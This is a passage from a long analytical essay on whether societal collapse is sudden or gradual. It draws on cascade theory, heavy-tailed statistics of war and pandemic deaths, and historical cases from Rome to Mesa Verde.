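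The suddenness of a failure is therefore poor evidence that it will last. Lasting collapse requires something that stops repair, such as destroyed equipment, or a failure so wide that no neighbouring system still works. A failure can also last longer if reserves run out before repairs finish. If a city's waterworks have fuel for 24 hours, they can run through a 16-hour blackout but not a 36-hour one. Losing water may close hospitals and keep repair crews at home, which prolongs the blackout. A milder version of this happened in Iberia, where voice communications failed at generators and local distribution companies and slowed the restart.

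We can't infer from one successful recovery how a society would cope if power, communications and transport failed for months across a continent. But the recovery does mean that anyone who predicts permanent collapse from a sudden cascade also needs to argue that society would not recover, and evidence about how fast cascades spread is not enough to support that.

### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

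Some researchers think the world is becoming more prone to cascades. In 2015 the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues set out a theory of "synchronous failure" in the journal Ecology and Society. They start from three trends: human activity has grown very large relative to the planet's resources, people and systems have become more closely connected, and they have become less diverse.

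In their view, these trends favour three processes. In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds up slowly until a system suddenly shifts. In "simultaneous stresses", several pressures that a system could bear separately combine to overwhelm it. A "ramifying cascade" spreads the failure to other systems. The researchers illustrated the theory with the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–09, and others have since applied it to the end of the Late Bronze Age.

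In a related account published in Global Sustainability in 2024, Michael Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues define a global polycrisis as crises in several of the world's systems that become causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. They argue that a crisis begins when a fast-moving trigger meets slow-moving stresses and pushes a system out of its equilibrium. Crises can then become linked because they share a stress, one sets off another, or each makes the other worse.

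The stresses correspond to the sandpile's steepening slope, and the trigger to its last grain. Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues describe the default of a single investment bank as the trigger of the 2007–08 financial crisis. But banks fail fairly often, and this failure did so much damage because debts had grown and capital had thinned over years. In Spain, the narrow voltage margin was a stress and the disconnection near Granada was a trigger.

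Neither theory has much evidence beyond case studies of crises that happened, which leave out the years when stresses were high and a trigger came but the system held. The theories can also explain a crisis by a slow build-up, a combination of pressures or a cascade, so it is hard to think of a past crisis that would not fit them.

Several crises at once are not strong evidence that the systems are entangled. Suppose five global systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a crisis in any year. At least two will be in crisis together in about one year in twelve, by chance alone. A proper test would record the stresses in advance, in calm years as well as bad ones, and check whether crises coincide more often than they would if the systems were independent.

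The theories are even weaker evidence that global catastrophe would be sudden. Lawrence and colleagues define a crisis as a departure from equilibrium caused by a fast trigger, so a decline without such a trigger counts as a stress, however much harm it does.

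## Whether great losses come from one event or many

If a society loses a tenth of its people over a century, most of the deaths might come from one plague or from dozens of smaller disasters. Which is more likely depends on how rare very large losses are compared with moderate ones. For some kinds of loss, mathematicians can prove that a huge total almost always comes from a single event, and this is the strongest formal argument for expecting sudden catastrophe.

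### Heavy tails and power laws

Nobody weighs ten times as much as the average adult, but some wars kill thousands of times as many people as a typical war. War deaths have a heavy tail, and body weights do not. The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law:

P(X > x) = (L ÷ x)^α.

Here X is the size of a loss, L is the smallest loss that counts, and α is the tail exponent. When α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. A lower α means a heavier tail.

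Two hypothetical kinds of disaster always kill at least 1,000 people, and one in ten of each kind kills more than 10,000. Deaths from the first kind follow a power law with α = 1. Deaths from the second follow an exponential distribution, in which every extra 9,000 deaths makes a disaster ten times rarer.

| Deaths exceed | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 130 |
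| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | never, in practice |

Someone who had seen only small disasters could hardly tell the two kinds apart.

When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The average of the recorded losses never settles, because a loss large enough to raise it again eventually occurs. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans whose heights follow a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people, then a giant who changed the average.

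### The sandpile

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed one cause of power laws. In their computer model, grains of sand drop one at a time onto a grid. A square that holds four grains topples and sends one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Grains that pass the edge are lost, and the next grain drops only after the avalanche ends. The pile grows until, on average, as many grains leave as arrive. From then on it produces avalanches of every size, from a single square to most of the grid. Physicists call this self-organised criticality because the pile reaches its critical state without anyone adjusting it.

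Every avalanche in the sandpile model starts with a single added grain, so large avalanches begin in the same way as small ones. The physicist Didier Sornette, who disputes this view of disasters, summarises it in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) as the idea that a large earthquake is one that started small and did not stop. No one can tell from records of past avalanches which grain will start a large one. But someone who knew the height of the pile on every square, and where the next grain would land, could calculate exactly what would happen when it landed.

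It is much less clear that societies work like this. In 2003 the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman used the sandpile to model the sizes of wars. A power law in the data, often cited in support of such models, is weak evidence for them because simpler processes also produce power laws. If an outbreak has an even chance each week of doubling or dying out, half of all outbreaks reach twice their starting size, a quarter reach four times and an eighth reach eight times. These sizes follow a power law with α = 1, although no stress has built up.

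The model also applies only when sand is added slowly and each avalanche finishes before more is added. But governments often face new pressures in the middle of a crisis, and afterwards they may change the rules so that the next crisis unfolds differently. Even real sand does not always behave like the model. In experiments around 1990, larger piles tended to release big avalanches at fairly regular intervals.

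### Why one loss dominates

The formal argument for sudden catastrophe needs only the heavy tail, whatever caused it. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) describes the "principle of one large jump", which insurers' mathematicians use to model ruin. Take n independent losses from the same heavy-tailed distribution. Then

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ÷ P(largest loss > x) → 1 as x grows.

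The chance that the total loss is enormous is almost the same as the chance that one loss is enormous by itself. This holds for "subexponential" distributions, a class that includes all power laws.

When two losses follow a power law, a very large total is more likely to come from one huge loss than from two large ones. If the losses are independent, each at least £1 million, and α = 1, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding £1 billion, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 500. The total would also pass £1 billion if both losses exceeded £500 million. Each has a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding that amount, so the chance that both do is 1 in 250,000. With exponential losses, by contrast, one very large loss is exactly as rare as two independent losses of half the size.

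With ten exponential losses, the largest makes up on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ÷ 10 = 29 per cent

of the total, however large the total is. Compare ten power-law losses with α = 2 and a minimum of £1 million. Their total averages £20 million. On the rare occasions when it reaches £100 million, the largest loss accounts for about 80 per cent of it, and at £1 billion for about 98 per cent. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) gives the textbook names for the two patterns. Heavy tails obey a "catastrophe principle", and many light tails a "conspiracy principle", because many moderate losses have to combine.

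The principle assumes a fixed number of losses. If 5,000 of these power-law losses occur over a long period, the total averages £10 billion, but the largest is typically only around £100 million. The argument therefore explains an unusually bad decade better than it explains slow damage over centuries. This limitation does not apply when α is below 1, because the total then averages only 1/(1 − α) times the largest loss, however many losses there are. For α = 0.5, that is twice the largest.

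### When each loss makes the next one worse

Independence is the premise most likely to fail in a society under strain. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how far the principle holds without it, and the answer depends on how the losses are related. The principle fails completely if the losses are always equal. If ten harvests are equally bad because they all come from the same exhausted soil, the worst accounts for 10 per cent of the total loss, even if the severity of soil exhaustion has a heavy tail. In other cases the principle holds despite strong dependence.

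Suppose each flood damages a town's defences, so the next one costs 30 per cent more. If the first flood costs £1 million, ten floods cost £42.6 million, more than four times the £10 million they would have cost if the town had repaired its defences each time. The last flood is the worst, but it accounts for only a quarter of the total, so most of the loss comes from the earlier floods.

Epidemics can leave lasting danger in a similar way. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models yearly influenza deaths with a power law that has an upper limit. In this model, the risk of a very deadly year is higher than usual after a pandemic and fades gradually.

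Researchers can partly restore independence by counting linked losses as one event. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) point out that the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Battle of France were not independent, which is why historians count both as part of the Second World War. A network cascade would usually count as one event for the same reason. But the more losses researchers merge, the less a single event implies about how quickly the losses occurred. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to world population is China's Three Kingdoms war, which killed up to 19 per cent of humanity and which Cirillo and Taleb date to 184–280. They discuss splitting long wars into 25-year pieces, but ask why the limit should be 25 years and not 17.

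### Deaths in wars

Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. For those above 25,000 deaths, they estimate a tail exponent of about 0.67, which would make the mean infinite. The true mean can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. They deal with this by transforming each death toll Y:

φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y) ÷ (H − L)),

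where H is the world's population. The transformation hardly changes ordinary wars. With H at 7.2 billion, 73 million deaths become 73.4 million. But 3.6 billion deaths become 5 billion, and a war that killed everyone would become infinite. Cirillo and Taleb fit a heavy tail to the transformed tolls and convert the result back into a finite "shadow mean". For wars above 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, it is 36.9 million, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million.

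The cap does little to weaken the single-event argument. On these estimates, if ten independent wars killed a billion people in total, the deadliest would typically account for all but a few per cent of the deaths.

A tail this heavy also makes quiet periods hard to interpret. Wars that killed more than five million people came 93 years apart on average, at very irregular intervals, so several decades without one are weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

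Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the relative peace since 1945 is more than luck. He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began about every 6.2 years before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. He kept the starting dates and drew the death tolls at random from the whole record, as if nothing had changed. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, there was a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. The post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years from 2003 to be statistically distinguishable from chance, or only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all.

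The 62 per cent supports the sceptics of progress less than it seems to, because it is the chance of a long peace at any point in the 181 years. People had a reason to single out the years after the Second World War, when nuclear weapons arrived. At Clauset's average of one war every 1.91 years, a fixed period of 64 years would contain about 34 wars, each with a one in four chance of being large. The chance of five or fewer large ones is about 11 per cent. That is much lower than 62 per cent, but it still isn't convincing evidence of a change.

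The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best known of those who see a decline of war, divides war deaths by world population because what matters to a person is the chance of dying in a war. Clauset objects that the population has grown so fast that this nearly always produces a decline. He also doubts that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Pinker's measure is reasonable for the risk to an individual, but it can't show whether the process that generates wars has changed. Pinker has also acknowledged that war sizes follow a power law and that a great war remains possible, so part of the dispute is about emphasis.

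A stronger reply uses the same 95 wars. In 2020 the statistician Céline Cunen and colleagues reported in the Journal of Peace Research that the distribution of battle deaths had probably changed for the better, most likely in 1950. They modelled wars of all sizes, which gave them more data than a test of only the largest. Clauset accepts that substantial evidence links alliances, trade and democracy to a lower likelihood of war. He also told the magazine Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need fewer years of peace to show a change. His results limit how large any improvement can have been, but they don't rule one out.

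### Deaths in pandemics

The record of pandemics is thinner. Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) examines 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people, roughly two-fifths of the total.

They estimated the tail from the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and report 1/α as 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The usual 95 per cent range therefore runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, and any value below 1 would imply a finite mean even without the cap. When they changed every death toll at random by up to 20 per cent, 10,000 times, the estimate consistently stayed above 1. This is a good check against errors in the old chronicles, but it doesn't make up for having only 25 large epidemics.

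In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) replied that a log-normal distribution fits the same record as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. Like a power law, it is subexponential, so a large enough total would still come mostly from one epidemic. But its tail eventually falls faster than that of any power law, so the two distributions can give enormously different probabilities of a pandemic worse than any in the record.

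Extrapolation makes such disagreements larger. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends a power law from past biological and chemical attacks to attacks that would kill more than five billion people, in a model it calls "naive". With α = 0.5, about 1 attack in 70,000 would be that deadly. The figure would be about 1 in 7,600 if α were 0.4, and about 1 in 660,000 if it were 0.6.

### Are the largest events different?

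Sornette argues that many of the largest events belong to a separate class, which he calls "dragon-kings". In his view, they arise when feedback amplifies a process beyond its usual range, and that feedback produces signs that can be looked for beforehand. If great events differ from small ones only in size, there are no such signs to find.

Sornette's main evidence comes from stock markets. The Nasdaq index of American shares falls by 10 per cent in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If daily losses were independent, three such days in a row would come once in about four million years, yet many crashes of that size have occurred in markets around the world within decades. He concludes that during a crash, each loss makes another more likely. He therefore measures each "drawdown", the whole fall from a peak until prices start to rise again. In a 20-year record of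 the Nasdaq, about 99 per cent of drawdowns fit one distribution, with a tail only slightly heavier than an exponential, and the remaining few are too large to fit it. Across many markets, about two-thirds of these outliers were crashes that followed large bubbles.

An experiment on epilepsy gives more direct evidence of a cause. Researchers gave rats a drug that makes brain cells excite one another more strongly. In nine rats on a low dose, seizure energies followed a power law. The 19 rats on a high dose also had more very large seizures than a power law would give, and these clustered around a typical size. One system can therefore produce either pattern, depending on how strongly its parts are linked.

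If Sornette is right, the largest losses are sudden but follow an observable build-up, and estimates of them based on ordinary losses will be too low. He reports that the European aerospace industry routinely tests composite structures by listening for the accelerating crackle that comes before they break. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he says his group warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. These successes are hard to judge without a count of the group's false warnings.

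The case for a separate class is also weaker outside the laboratory. Some seismologists think that large faults produce "characteristic" earthquakes, large ones that occur more often than the number of smaller earthquakes would suggest. Others reply that this surplus disappears when researchers pool the data from different faults. Sornette acknowledges that there is no single way to identify a dragon-king and recommends using several tools, but the more tools researchers try, the more likely they are to find an outlier by chance. His first example, the unusual size of Paris among French cities, is a single data point.

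In 2013 David Brée and Nathan Joseph tested the forecasting method by fitting Sornette's bubble model to 11 crashes in the Hong Kong stock market between 1970 and 2008, with mixed results. Only seven of the fits had parameters within the ranges that Sornette and a colleague had specified. The model could have predicted the large fall of 2008, but Brée and Joseph rejected the mechanism proposed to explain why it works.

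## How quickly past societies collapsed

Historians cannot judge from death tolls alone how fast a society collapsed. They also have to decide what collapsed and when the collapse began and ended, and those decisions sometimes determine the answer in advance.

### Definitions and dates

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter gives one of the best-known definitions of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He says that a society has collapsed when it loses a significant part of an established level of social and political complexity rapidly, in no more than a few decades. Signs of this include fewer ranks and specialised jobs, weaker central control, less trade and less monumental building. He classes slower or milder losses as weakness and decline.

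Suppose 100 states lose most of their complexity, 30 of them within a few decades and 70 over two centuries. A list that follows Tainter's definition will contain only the 30, so every collapse on it will be fast. Researchers can use such a list to study why rapid collapses happen, but not to show that states usually fall quickly. Using it to support Ferguson's inference about great powers is therefore circular.

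Even Tainter's own cases do not fit easily with his definition of collapse as rapid. He examines the western Roman Empire at length, but 70 years passed between the invasion across the Rhine in 406 and the removal of the last emperor in Italy in 476.

Lists of famous collapses also leave out societies that declined slowly or recovered. The Ottoman Empire began to lose its European lands after its failed siege of Vienna in 1683, but lasted until 1922. The Roman Empire broke into three parts in the third century and had dozens of emperors and pretenders, but it was reunited by 274. If it had stayed divided, historians might now treat the 260s as a classic case of sudden collapse.

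The dates of collapse are also uncertain. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a collection of start and end dates for more than 440 states over about 5,000 years. Kemp warns that the dates are rough and often stand for processes that took decades. For example, 1177 BC is the usual date for the collapse of the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean, but they did not all fall in that year. Some states have more than one plausible end date. The Byzantine Empire could be said to have ended in 1204, when Crusaders took Constantinople and partitioned the empire, or in 1453, when the Ottomans took the city for good.

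Kemp left out 30 polities, including the Maya and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain or disputed. These exclusions are sensible for a list of dates, but they may bias it towards sudden endings, since a polity that faded over a century is harder to date than one a conqueror abolished.

Archaeological dating can make a sudden collapse look gradual as easily as it can make a gradual one look sudden. The uncertainty range of a single radiocarbon date often spans a century or more. If raiders burned ten villages in one summer, the dates from those villages might suggest a slow decline, and if people instead left the villages one at a time over 80 years, the same dates might fit a single disaster.

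### Five cases compared

Five well-known cases took anything from a few months to about 150 years, and the answer changes with what we measure.

| Case | What fell | How long it took | Slow erosion beforehand | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Roman Empire | Central government, army and taxation | 70 to 100 years | Disputed | The eastern empire, Latin, the Church |
| Classic Maya, southern lowlands | Kingship, monuments and most of the urban population | About 150 years for the region, but days for some cities | War, inequality and pressure on land | Northern cities, Maya languages and farming |
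| Late Bronze Age eastern Mediterranean | The Hittite Empire, the Greek palaces and long-distance trade | Roughly 50 to 100 years | Disputed | A weaker Egypt, the Phoenician cities |
| Soviet Union | One state and its planned economy | Four months after a failed coup, or six years after reforms began | Decades of slowing growth | Fifteen successor states and many of the same officials |
| Rapa Nui | Most of the population, after 1862 | About 15 years | Loss of forest over centuries, with no sign of an early crash | The Rapanui people and language |

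Historians disagree most about Rome. Peter Heather and Bryan Ward-Perkins each published a book in 2005 arguing that the western empire fell violently and that its fall did great harm. Heather thinks the empire was still prosperous in the fourth century. In 376 the Huns drove Gothic peoples to the Danube frontier, and other groups crossed the Rhine thirty years later. Provinces that invaders seized stopped paying taxes, so the government could afford fewer soldiers and lost more provinces. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and with it the rich taxes of North Africa. This positive feedback between lost taxes and lost provinces would explain how a strong state could fall within a lifetime.

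Ward-Perkins looked at what ordinary people owned, such as pots, roof tiles and coins. In Britain, wheel-made pottery and tiled roofs almost disappeared within a few decades of the end of Roman rule around 410. Italy's economy shrank more slowly, and much of the eastern Mediterranean prospered until about 600.

Since the 1970s Peter Brown and other historians have described the same centuries as a long transformation. Roman law, Latin and Christianity outlasted the emperors, and the Gothic king Theodoric ruled Italy after 493 with a senate and consuls. This is good evidence of cultural continuity, but it doesn't count against a fast political collapse, because institutions like the church can survive after the state loses its ability to tax. The case for a collapse within a lifetime is strong for the western state and for Britain's economy, but much weaker for the Roman world as a whole.

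The Maya cities of the southern lowlands show that sudden local failures can add up to a slow regional one. Attackers burned the centre of Aguateca around 810, and its people fled so quickly that they left their belongings on the floor. But people in other cities kept raising monuments for decades, and the last one dated in the Maya Long Count calendar is from 909. The region therefore declined much like the 100 lakes whose thresholds are spread out. Kemp describes two similar droughts at the Maya city of Caracol. The city came through the first with few signs of trouble, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The severity of the drought seems to have mattered less than the war and inequality that divided the city by the time of the second.

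Several connected states in the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within a short period. Attackers destroyed the trading city of Ugarit in about 1185 BC, the Hittite Empire broke up at about the same time, and Greece lost the use of writing for about four centuries. In 2023 Sturt Manning and colleagues reported in Nature that tree rings from central Anatolia record an exceptionally severe drought in about 1198–1196 BC. A three-year drought would be a fast trigger, but archaeologists still disagree about how weak these states already were.

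The Soviet Union is the clearest example of abrupt political collapse. A coup failed in August 1991 and the state ceased to exist in December. Economic growth had been slowing for decades, and in 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd predicted the Soviet system's fall, partly because infant mortality had started to rise. The collapse caused great hardship, and life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. But the railways kept running and most people stayed where they were, so a measure based on population would show no collapse.

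For many years Rapa Nui was the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) made famous the account in which the islanders cut down their forest, ran short of food and died in large numbers before Europeans arrived in 1722. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested this in *Nature* with the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A severe crash leaves a trace in DNA, because everyone born later descends from a small number of survivors. The researchers found no such trace from the 1600s. Fifteen genomes are a small sample, but each contains DNA from many ancestors, so they are strong evidence against a severe early crash. The islanders did lose their forest, but the results suggest that the population grew until the 1860s. The fast collapse came from outside, when slave raiders from Peru carried off perhaps half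 of the islanders and smallpox followed. By 1877 only about 110 people remained.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

Famous cases can't show what is typical, so some researchers have studied large sets of states. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. For each age, they estimated what share of the states that had lasted that long ended at that age.

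Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes an analysis of 324 pre-modern states from Kemp's collection and 291 polities from Seshat, a database of past societies. In both sets, a state's yearly risk of ending rose over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) compares this with human ageing, in which the risk of death doubles every six or seven years. Because the risk for states stops rising, a few last much longer than usual.

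Two imaginary groups of states show what the method can detect. In the first, every state has a 0.5 per cent risk each year of ending, whatever its age. In the second, the yearly risk starts at zero, rises steadily to 1 per cent at age 200 and stays there. In each group, the share of states that survives to a given age is e^(−R), where R is the sum of the yearly risks up to that age.

| Age | Ended by then, constant risk | Ended by then, rising risk |
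|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 22% | 6% |
| 100 years | 39% | 22% |
| 200 years | 63% | 63% |
| 400 years | 86% | 95% |

Both groups have lost the same share of their states by age 200, but states in the second group rarely end early. An earlier study of 42 empires had found the constant pattern, in which an empire's risk of ending was the same at age 20 as at age 200. The newer result is more convincing because it comes from far more states. However, the agreement between the two databases is weaker support than it looks, because Kemp used Seshat as one of his main sources.

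When a group contains both fragile and robust states, the fragile ones end early, so the average risk falls with age even if no state ever changes. The risk rose despite this common source of error, so the effect of ageing may be stronger than the measured rise. The same error may partly explain the levelling off after two centuries, because the states that survive that long tend to be the most robust.

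The rise could also be an error caused by which states were included. Kemp's collection includes only polities with institutions that could work without their ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died might therefore be missing, which would make young states look safer than they were.

Scheffer and colleagues see the rising risk as evidence that states lose resilience as they age, and suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions as possible reasons. That is plausible, but survival analysis doesn't measure resilience. Older states may also have faced larger shocks, perhaps because they had grown rich enough to attract stronger enemies.

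The results also don't measure how long an ending took, because each state has a single end date. Some of the endings were not disasters. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, warns users that the collection does not distinguish large losses of population from changes of ruling elite. The change from Roman republic to Roman empire can count as the end of a state, and so can a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another.

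### Signs of lost resilience before a collapse

If resilience declines, recovery from small disturbances should get slower. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for this slowing among the maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States. The farmers built with timber, and tree rings show the year they cut each beam, so the researchers had a yearly count of felled trees from AD 500 to 1300. They assumed that unrest and lack of confidence would disturb the normal pace of building.

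Building rose and fell in several long waves, and five times people abandoned established settlements, customs or styles of pottery. Researchers removed the long-term trend from each wave and measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, usually of 60 years. Autocorrelation rose before four of these five transformations. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 randomised versions of each series and calculated that a rise this consistent would occur by chance about four times in 1,000.

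Bad harvests alone do not explain these changes. Poor years for maize occurred throughout every period, often without ending it, and some were worse than those just before a transformation. Other evidence suggests that violence grew towards the end of three periods. *Ecosystem impacts by the Ancestral Puebloans of Chaco Canyon, New Mexico, USA* mentions another possible slow cause, that people at Chaco Canyon had cleared woodland and caused erosion before the droughts of the mid-twelfth century.

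This study is some of the best evidence that societies lose resilience before they change. But the team chose the starting date of each collapse by eye and studied only the years before a collapse, so nobody can tell how often the same signals would have been false alarms. Felled trees are also an indirect measure of how people felt about their society.

The largest transformation, the complete abandonment of the region in the late 1200s, had no clear warning signal. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that outside pressures, including a harsh change in climate, must have caused it. But the last period was so short that they had to use a 20-year window, and they accept that the signal may be missing by chance.

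Evidence in *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* (Ortman, 2026) suggests that this society had also become fragile. The population of the central Mesa Verde region grew from a few thousand to about 26,000 over some 650 years. By the mid-1200s the best land was full, and many families had settled where crops would fail in a dry decade. When drought came in 1275, as many as a third of the people were on land that could produce no crop in at least five of the next ten years. The farmers on better land had too little food to spare. People had been leaving slowly before 1250, but perhaps 15,000 left in the 1270s, and the region was probably empty by 1285.

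So a society can become fragile over generations without giving the usual statistical signal. The number of people on drought-prone land would have been a better warning than the pattern of building, much as falling temperature was a better sign of trouble in beehives than rising variance. However, *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) did find a signal before the same event. It compared Mesa Verde with the Zuni area, where a milder change took place at about the same time. Settlement sizes became more varied before both changes, but social institutions became more varied only before the abandonment of Mesa Verde. With only two cases, the difference could easily be a coincidence.

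The Mesa Verde collapse also looks different once the migrants are taken into account. Mesa Verde lost its entire population within about 35 years, but most of the people survived. Most of those who left walked about 400 kilometres to the Rio Grande valley in New Mexico, where their descendants still live. Raiders killed some people during the collapse, including at least 40 in a battle at one village. The migrants suffered at first, but Ortman concludes that they were much better off in the long run.

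The records for Neolithic Europe are much coarser. In 2016 the anthropologist Sean Downey and colleagues looked for signs of declining resilience in populations that had boomed after farming arrived and later collapsed. They added up the probabilities from many radiocarbon dates, reasoning that more people leave more remains to date. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* supports this approach, because the method's results match an independent estimate of population growth from the ages of people buried in cemeteries. *Early warning signals of demographic collapse* (Downey and Haas, 2017), a summary of the work, reports that autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions.

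The timing of the warnings was not very useful. IFLScience reports that the population of the Paris Basin grew for more than 1,200 years and crashed about 6,225 years ago. The warnings appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, roughly 575 and 75 years before the crash. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse (2016)* says that the researchers also used the signals to predict, with remarkable accuracy, which communities would collapse. But *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that most regions had a boom and then a decline. That left few stable regions in which a false alarm could have occurred.

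### Why societies might erode slowly and fall fast

Tainter attributes collapse to the diminishing returns of complexity. A society solves its problems by adding officials, soldiers or canals. The cheapest and most useful additions come first, so each later one costs more for what it achieves.

A made-up formula shows how this could weaken a state that still looks strong. Suppose that a state with C units of complexity uses C units of resources to maintain it and gets 10√C units of resources in return. At 25 units of complexity, the state gets 50 units of resources and has a surplus of 25. At 81, it gets 90 but has a surplus of only 9, and at 100 it has no surplus. A drought that destroyed 15 units of resources would leave the state at 25 with a surplus of 10 and the state at 81 with a shortfall of 6.

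The formula explains why a state becomes more vulnerable, but not why it collapses quickly. A state at 81 units could dismiss some officials each year until it returned to 25, and would be better off at every step. The Byzantine Empire did something similar in the seventh century, when it lost its richest provinces, cut back its expensive institutions and survived for another 800 years. For a state to collapse suddenly, something has to prevent it from retreating gradually. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that elites defend arrangements that benefit them, people are reluctant to abandon things they have invested heavily in, and most people follow the majority. Discontent can then build up until many people abandon the old order at the same time, as in Kuran's theory of revolution.

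The historian Peter Turchin attributes collapse to cycles in population and politics. In his account, a long period of population growth drives wages down and rents up, which enriches the elite and increases its numbers. Eventually there are too many ambitious people for the available positions, and the state runs short of money. Rival leaders recruit followers among the poor, and unrest may continue for decades. In 2010 Turchin predicted in Nature that instability in the United States would peak around 2020. This looks like a success, but one forecast is little evidence for a general theory. Resilience gives the length of his cycles as 100 to 300 years, a range that seems wide enough to fit almost any state's troubles.

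Population growth can also suddenly lower living standards. *The Invisible Cliff* models farmers who settle empty land, live comfortably for a long time, and then fall quickly into lasting poverty. If a population doubles every 70 years, half of the land is still free 70 years before it is full, and three-quarters is free 140 years before. People may have little reason to worry until the last few generations. The model produces prolonged hardship rather than the end of a state, but such hardship would leave a state less protected against drought.

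The chemist Ugo Bardi argues that societies decline faster than they grow. He calls this the Seneca effect, after the Roman philosopher who wrote that growth is slow and ruin is rapid. In Bardi's models, an economy grows by using up a resource, and it pollutes as it grows. Eventually the resource runs short while the accumulated pollution is still doing damage, so the economy shrinks faster than it grew.

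Bardi's pattern is that societies decline faster than they grow, but the decline can still be slow. The Ottoman Empire fits the pattern because it grew for nearly four centuries and shrank for about 240 years, or some ten generations. The pattern also has exceptions. The Mongols built the largest land empire in history in about 70 years, but one of the empire's successor states, the Golden Horde, lasted until 1502.

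In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp calls societies "Goliaths" if a few people dominate the rest by force. They arise where rulers can seize stored grain, control the best weapons and keep people from leaving. Inequality then grows, rival elites compete for wealth, and ordinary people have less and less reason to defend the state, until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. Kemp also argues that many people lived better after such collapses because they no longer had to support their rulers. The theory fits Caracol well. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure inequality in many states at the same age and see whether the more unequal ones ended sooner.

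Archaeologists who stress continuity object to the search for a general pattern. Guy Middleton argues in *Understanding Collapse* (2017) that in most famous cases a government or an elite way of life ended, while people and much of their culture carried on. In 2012 the geographer Karl Butzer compared five Old World cases in the journal PNAS and concluded that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt. He thought writers who concentrate on droughts and other stresses underestimate how well societies limit the damage and rebuild. *The Cultural Project*, a study of Neolithic Alsace, notes that archaeologists disagree about whether collapse is gradual or rapid, and that proposed single causes are often very hard to document.

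These objections are strong against popular accounts in which a whole people vanishes, but weaker against the claim that states can fall quickly, which Middleton's account allows. Butzer's conclusion, like Tainter's, depends on what he chose to count. The Soviet Union and Mesa Verde show that some collapses are fast, but no study has yet measured how long collapse takes in a fair sample of states.

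### From regions to a global society

Nearly all of these cases come from farming societies with neighbours. At Mesa Verde every household grew at least some of its own food, and families who could not stay could move to places like the Rio Grande valley. If food production failed across the whole world, people would have no such place to go. Only about a quarter of the world's workers now farm, and many of them need fuel, fertiliser and seed from far away. The survival of ordinary people after past political collapses is thus weaker evidence of safety today than it first appears.

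Some differences favour modern societies. Butzer warned against applying historical models to the present without allowing for the growth of knowledge and wider public participation in decisions. The farmers around Mesa Verde could not move large amounts of food and had no surplus nearby, while governments today can ship grain from another continent after a local drought. Such links protect countries against local shocks but also expose them to failures elsewhere, as lending does among banks.

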